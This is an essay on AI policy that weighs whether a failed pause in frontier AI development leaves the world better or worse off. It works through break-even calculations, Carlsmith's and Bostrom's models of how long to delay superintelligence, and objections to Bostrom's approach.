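A government might think the advocates were honest and the downsides of a pause acceptable, but still conclude that another pause would achieve nothing. Several years without a solution are some evidence for that. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that research during a pause can solve alignment and that, if it can, it has a 20% chance of succeeding each year. A three-year pause then has about a 24% chance of success. If it fails, the government should lower its 50% estimate to about 34%, which gives a second three-year pause about a 17% chance of success.

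The second pause is therefore about a third less promising than the first, but far from hopeless. The calculation also assumes that researchers do the same kind of work both times. If the first pause kept them away from the most capable models, or most of them spent it in other jobs, its failure is weak evidence about a pause that put thousands of them to work on those models.

Failing to solve alignment during a pause is a reason to doubt that more waiting would help, but it is also a reason to think that going ahead is more dangerous than it seemed. If alignment has turned out to be harder than people hoped, more capable systems are riskier than people thought. Engineers who spend three years failing to find a way to strengthen a bridge have good reason to doubt that a fourth year will help, but no reason to let heavier lorries cross it.

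Politicians may still find the bad argument attractive, because it supports what the industry and perhaps much of the public would want by then. Advocates could make it less attractive by agreeing before the pause on what a lack of progress would mean. For example, the law could require tighter limits on new models if researchers missed certain targets, though a later government could repeal that law.

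### Whether a second pause is easier

People who want to save a pause for later tend to assume that public patience is limited, and that pausing over today's models would use up the patience governments will need when the danger is greater. Supporters of an early pause think governments would get better at pausing with practice. They argue that a second pause would be easier than the first, and that nobody should want to attempt a first pause when the stakes are highest.

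A first pause would leave laws, trained inspectors, records of where the chips are, and officials who had learned which rules companies could evade. It would also show that a pause is possible. Supporters argue that many people dislike AI but feel powerless because they have heard that nobody can stop technological progress. If they saw their governments stop it for three years, they might ask for more, whatever researchers had discovered.

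Sceptics again point to the pandemic. Scientists learned a great deal from it, and governments now know how to produce vaccines faster, but many people think badly of the restrictions. Practice helps only if most people believe afterwards that the measure was fair and worked reasonably well. A real pause is also poor practice, because so much else happens at the same time that governments may not be able to tell which parts of it worked.

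Earlier pauses give supporters of a pause some encouragement, because some were followed by another. The nuclear powers followed their failed moratorium with a treaty, the American government suspended funding for dangerous virus experiments a second time, and OpenAI stopped training again within weeks of resuming. In each case, the people in charge had already paused once, and a new danger gave them a reason to pause again. These examples can't show how many failed pauses were never repeated.

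The machinery of a pause might matter less inside the United States than supporters think. A frightened government could stop the few companies at the frontier within days and work out the details later. An agreement with China would take far longer, because each side would have to trust the inspections and convince the other of the danger. Inspectors who had already spent three years counting chips in both countries could save much of that time.

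Later warnings, even if believed, could lead to a second pause only if the first ended on decent terms. Carlsmith argues that two countries may each prefer to go slowly as long as the other does, since a race could destroy both, but that their expectations can be self-fulfilling, so if each assumes the other will cheat, both will race. If both sides complied with the first pause until it expired on schedule, they would have a reason to expect cooperation next time, even with alignment unsolved. If one side caught the other training a secret model, they might be unable to pause again even if they agreed completely about the danger of AI.

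## Whether partial safety gains outweigh a faster restart

A failed pause may end in a jump in capability, erase careful developers' lead and make people doubt later warnings. Researchers may also learn a good deal during the pause about making AI safer. Whether the world is better off depends partly on how much harm the jump causes.

### Why a steep rise might be worse

In the earlier example, developers who work carefully through their stored chips after a three-year cap ends advance as far in one year as the old trend would have taken them in 2.8. If a new generation of models used to arrive every six months, one now arrives about every nine weeks. That is enough time for a safety team to run its standard tests, but the team is unlikely to have time to also find an unfamiliar kind of deception, work out what causes it and change the next model's training, because by then the next model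 is nearly finished.

Institutions adapt even more slowly. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law would be responding to models five or six generations old by the time it voted. Employers, schools and courts would barely have learned what one generation could do before the next replaced it.

The months lost to a jump may also be the most valuable, because researchers learn most about a dangerous model from one that closely resembles it, and stronger models can do more of the research themselves.

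The usual reply is that total time and knowledge count too. Suppose that when governments impose the cap, developers are three years away from a dangerous level of capability at the old rate. Methods keep improving slowly under the cap, and developers restart carefully. Researchers would then have this much time before developers reach the dangerous level:

| Time spent with | No pause | Three-year cap |
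|---|---|---|
| Models no stronger than the cap allows | 5 months | 36 months |
| Stronger models | 31 months | 11 months |
| Total | 36 months | 47 months |

Under the cap, researchers get 31 more months with weaker models and 20 fewer with stronger ones. They learn more overall unless a month with the stronger models is more than about one and a half times as useful as a month with the weaker ones. Someone who expects little from further work on weak models, as Belrose did with GPT-4, will think researchers learn less under the cap.

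AI capabilities may rise steeply even without a pause, because AI systems already do much of the research. If AI doubled the pace of progress in both cases once models passed the cap's level, researchers would have about 15 months with the stronger models without a pause, and five to six months after one. The pause would then take away only about ten of those months. It would leave researchers worse off only if a month with stronger models were worth more than three months with weaker ones.

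Counting months this way may make the pause look better than it is, though. Some work takes more than five months, such as watching how a model behaves over half a year of ordinary use. Falling from 15 months to five could therefore do more damage than falling from 31 to 11, even though fewer months are lost.

### The break-even condition

A failed pause leaves the world better off than no pause if

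safety progress > harm from the jump + harm from the lost lead + harm from lost credibility + background risk during the pause

Each term is in percentage points of risk. Safety progress here means only what the pause adds to what researchers would have achieved anyway by the time developers reached the same level of capability. Background risk is the chance that something other than advanced AI, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity or its prospects in the meantime.

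Suppose a three-year pause lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point a year, and background risk is 0.1 points a year. The pause gains 3 points and costs 0.3, so it has made things worse only if the other three harms add up to more than 2.7 points. Slower safety progress leaves less room for them:

| Safety progress a year | Gain over three years | Background risk | Harm the pause can absorb |
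|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 points | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.3 | None; already 0.3 worse |

A pause that produces no safety progress makes things worse even if development restarts smoothly and nobody loses a lead. It could still leave the world better off if one of the supposed harms turned out to be a benefit, for example because companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

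The 0.3 figure is probably too high for most failed pauses. It is based on superintelligence arriving three years later, but developers who catch up after a pause shorten that delay. In the cap example, the lasting delay is 0.8 years, which adds less than 0.1 points of background risk. When the recovered share, α, is high, the delay adds less background risk but the jump adds more risk.

Nobody has measured the other harms, but invented numbers show how they might add up. In the example from Carlsmith about two rival countries, the chance of extinction is ten points higher if the less careful one builds superintelligence first. If a pause made that outcome 10 percentage points more likely, the lost lead would cost one point. Suppose also that

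- the jump raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 21.5%, which costs 1.5 points;
- a later pause would lower the risk by 5 points, and the first one's failure makes it 10 percentage points less likely, which costs 0.5 points.

The three harms add up to 3 points, but the pause can offset only 2.7, so it leaves the world slightly worse off. If safety progress had been 1.2 points a year instead of 1, the pause could have offset 3.3 points and left the world slightly better off. Nobody knows these numbers nearly precisely enough to say whether a typical failed pause does more harm than good.

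### Carlsmith's threshold

Carlsmith estimates how much safety progress would justify an ideal pause, meaning one that binds every relevant developer, starts and stops when it should, and has no side effects apart from the delay. Even that delay would do harm, because people would go on dying and humanity would remain exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent.

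About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. One estimate puts background existential risk at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both the yearly deaths and the background risk, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The threshold is near the low end for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival and near the top for someone who counts only the deaths of living people.

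Carlsmith thinks researchers could quite easily keep lowering the risk by more than the threshold for some years, though maybe not for decades. If the risk starts out moderately high, the easiest safety work should be enough at first. Later the gains shrink, and the risk may be low enough that going ahead looks better than waiting.

The risk reduction needed to offset the deaths during a year's wait is less than 0.75 percentage points when AI is very dangerous. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, each person who dies while waiting for it would have had a 50% chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway. Each year's wait then has to lower the risk by only about 0.4 points.

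A delay-only pause violates the assumption that the pause ends when it should, and it may end just when another year would be especially useful. The threshold also excludes the harms from the jump, the lost lead and the lost credibility. If those harms totaled 3 points, a three-year pause would need an extra point of safety progress each year to offset them.

Other assumptions could shift the threshold in either direction. Carlsmith wouldn't be surprised if the first years after safe superintelligence were still dangerous. If so, waiting does less harm than the calculation suggests. Existing AI tools might also reduce disease or improve defences against pandemics during a pause. But AI may also make it easier to create biological weapons, and defences may not keep up. If background risk rose to 0.5 points a year, the three-year pause in the example could cause only 1.5 points of other harm,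 instead of 2.7, before it left the world worse off.

This possibility is his biggest doubt about long delays. He still expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years, especially if it cared about future generations. But the real world is less wise and less coordinated, and he thinks the most important questions about restraint are about what happens in practice.

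### Bostrom's model

Bostrom concludes that less delay is justified, largely because he counts only people who are alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may bring a more skilful surgeon, but the patient may die first.

His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately therefore raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would fall to 33%.

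The next step is to let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate of *m*₀ = 0.025 before superintelligence (one in 40) and *m*₁ = 0.0007 afterwards (one in 1,400). The chance that a launch kills everyone, *p*, falls at a steady rate *r*. If the launch happens at time *t*, life expectancy is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁

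The first part is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when

*p*(*t*) = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Above that level of risk, another year of safety research saves more life than the wait costs. Below it, the wait costs more. The formula gives these results:

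| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of what remains | Launch once risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Very productive research achieves most of its safety gains quickly, so a long wait is unnecessary, while waiting is mostly pointless if research achieves almost nothing. If research achieves nothing at all, any delay shortens life expectancy unless the risk is above 97%.

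Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's model is much too high, though he hasn't fully worked out why it differs from his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rates probably differ because Bostrom's model makes death equally likely every year, whereas most people die in old age. Carlsmith's rate is better for a short pause, but it would be too low for a wait of several decades, because today's population would grow old in that time.

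If the risk starts at 50%, a three-year pause has to lower it by 3.7 percentage points to break even at Bostrom's death rate, but by only 0.9 points at the lower rate.

Bostrom then adds several refinements, none of which changes the general pattern much. If people care less about the distant future, a very long life is worth less to them and they should wait longer. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less. Most people wouldn't accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and allowing for that caution lengthens the wait.

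#### Why the model favours a late pause

The timing of a pause matters more. Bostrom expects safety research to progress at a moderate rate until developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers can't yet study the system that worries them. Once it exists, he divides the time before full deployment into four stages:

- for weeks or months, researchers learn very quickly by testing the real system and using it to help them;
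- for about another year, they still make fast progress;
- for several years after that, progress returns to roughly its earlier rate;
- eventually, it becomes very slow.

The best pause in this model usually starts once AGI exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases it is worth speeding up AI development beforehand, so that researchers reach the productive stages of safety research sooner. These stages are assumptions about how that research will go, and nobody can check them before AGI exists.

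Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI arrives, and research during a pause at that point removes a third of it in the first three months, a third of what is left in the following year, and 5% a year after that. If these figures are roughly right, a late pause does better than an early one even if both collapse after 15 months. The late pause would have lowered the risk to about 9%, while the early pause would have gained only 15 months of moderate progress. However, a late collapse leaves developers with a finished system that they could deploy the next day.

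On the same figures, the best length for the pause depends on whose interests count. After 15 months, each further year lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point. Someone who counts only living people and uses a death rate of 0.75% would end the pause then. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and puts background risk at 0.1 percentage points a year, would wait another 29 years, until the risk had fallen to about 2%.

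Bostrom also examines what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Its risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time, and one with a 20% chance fails 20% of the time, so a single pass quadruples the odds that a system is the safer of the two. The tests are much worse at separating a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

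With tests like these, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A pause with a fixed end date can't adjust to the results. A government would learn from three years of failed tests that resuming was dangerous, but developers would still be free to resume on the date in the law.

#### How a pause can backfire

The models assume that people can simply choose the launch date. Bostrom knows that they can't, and lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several of these, such as discredited warnings, explosive progress after the pause, and AI development moving to less scrupulous companies or countries, correspond to terms in the break-even condition. In an extreme case, a pause might last until people could run dangerous AI models on home computers, where no government could control the models.

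Other harms on his list have no place in that condition. As well as AI work shifting to the military, he worries that:

- companies might spend their effort on paperwork that makes nobody safer;
- accusations of cheating might lead to conflict between countries;
- a recession might make people more hostile to one another;
- the system for enforcing the pause might help a government become totalitarian.

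A full calculation would have to include these, so the three-year pause in the example probably breaks even at less than 2.7 points of harm from the jump, the lost lead and the lost credibility.

Some of the listed harms come from campaigning for a pause, and can happen even if there is no pause. Campaigners might become violent, AI companies might respond by sidelining safety researchers, or rival countries might notice how much the technology matters and race harder. These are reasons against starting a campaign, but by the time a government has to decide whether to pause, many of them will already have happened or not, whatever it decides. Bostrom adds that even an unsuccessful campaign might do some good, for example by making governments more willing to fund safety research.

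He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It is delay-only by design, and he thinks it carries less risk of most of the harms on his list. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so the pause would be short.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He objects that it leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter. Carlsmith also considers ignoring them a glaring moral omission.

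A small concern for future people changes the results a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who wants only to maximise the life expectancy of living people would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

Haggstrom also objects that the paper replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. He thinks most people would be appalled by the suggestion that they should accept a large chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live a thousand years. He calls the reply that they don't understand their own interests a kind of paternalism he doesn't support. Others have pointed out that people want their children to grow up, want the world to continue after them, and may not want to live in a world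 they can't understand.

The paper also doesn't discuss consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a permanent ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A pause could provide time to ask them. If it ended because one country broke the pause agreement, it would do little to secure their consent, although people would have had longer to understand what developers were planning.

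In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the share of humanity that superintelligence is expected to kill. One critic noted that his simplest calculation therefore treats a 96% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 96% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Many people who might accept the gamble for themselves would refuse to kill nearly everyone else for the survivors' benefit. The calculation also omits outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to permanently dominate everyone else.

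Another objection is that the life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch is arbitrary, but changing it has little effect on the result. If risk falls by 10% a year, raising life expectancy to a million years would increase the level of risk at which people should launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Once the benefit of a successful launch is very large, making it larger hardly changes how long people should wait.

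Critics argue more convincingly that there are other ways to extend life. Bostrom finds that longer waits would make sense if medicine greatly reduced death rates without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. Existing AI systems would remain in use during most proposed pauses and could help with medical research. Some critics also mention preserving people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Carlsmith thinks the chance of revival is well below 50%, and points out that even a 50% chance would only halve the harm from waiting.

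Finally, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an excuse. He argues that readers will remember the comparison with surgery and may treat it as advice, while Bostrom can say that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. The paper does state that its analysis supports no particular policy. Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he wouldn't argue that this moral view is correct, only that it might form part of a better one. He also said that governments give little weight to people who don't yet exist. His critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

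This disagreement over a failed pause is mostly about how much safety progress would justify it. A government that cares only about its living citizens may need several times as much progress as one that also cares about humanity's future. If the pause produced no safety progress, both would have reason to regret it, unless they thought catastrophe was nearly certain.

### If catastrophe is nearly certain

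Someone who thinks superintelligence built with present methods has a 95% chance of killing everyone sees the break-even condition differently. On that estimate, the jump, the lost lead and the lost credibility can add at most five percentage points to the risk, and the pause gives 8 billion people more time to live.

How long a failed pause delays catastrophe depends on α. If developers catch up completely, catastrophe arrives when it would have without the pause. The three-year cap in the earlier example delays it by about ten months, and a ban that also slows growth in computing power to twofold a year delays it by nearly two years. Campaigners who value a failed pause for the extra years therefore have good reason to want it to cover hardware and research as well as large training runs.

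Even in Bostrom's model, a delay without safety progress can make sense when the risk is very high. If the risk is 99%, a launch now gives people an average of 14 years to live, and a launch three years later gives them about 16. At a risk of 90%, the same delay lowers the average from 140 years to 133, because the average depends mostly on the one-in-ten chance of living for 1,400 years. A person who would rather have three more ordinary years than a small chance of a thousand would accept the delay at a much lower risk.

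A failed pause could do harm even if catastrophe is already likely. If humanity has a 5% chance of survival, and all of it depends on governments agreeing to a lasting halt, then a failed pause that made such a halt half as likely would lower the chance of survival to 2.5%. That drop is small compared with a 95% risk of catastrophe, but it is half of the chance humanity had. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain can therefore reasonably welcome the extra time from a short pause and still worry about how it ends.

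### If the risk is low

If misalignment has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, even a pause that solved alignment completely could lower that chance by only one percentage point. A three-year pause that didn't solve alignment but halved the risk would gain 0.5 points. Background risk during the pause could offset up to 0.3 points, leaving a net gain of as little as 0.2, and a slight loss of lead or credibility would then be enough to make the pause a mistake.

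A three-year delay that lowers extinction risk by half a percentage point looks much worse if one counts individual deaths. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction is equivalent to preventing 40 million deaths, while about 180 million people die of other causes in three years. Superintelligence wouldn't save all of them, but if it saved more than about a quarter, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

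Carlsmith complains that advocates sometimes support restraint even when the risk from AI is 1% or less, without asking how fast safety research is reducing that risk. They may also want restraint to continue until somebody can formally prove that AI is safe. By then, another year of waiting might add more background risk than the AI risk it removes.

But few people can be confident that the risk is as low as 1%. Someone who thinks it is probably 1%, but sees a 10% chance that it is really 30%, faces an average risk of 3.9%. For them, much of the value of a pause is in learning which figure is right. If tests during the pause pointed to 30%, a government could extend the pause if it still controlled the restart, but otherwise could only warn its citizens.
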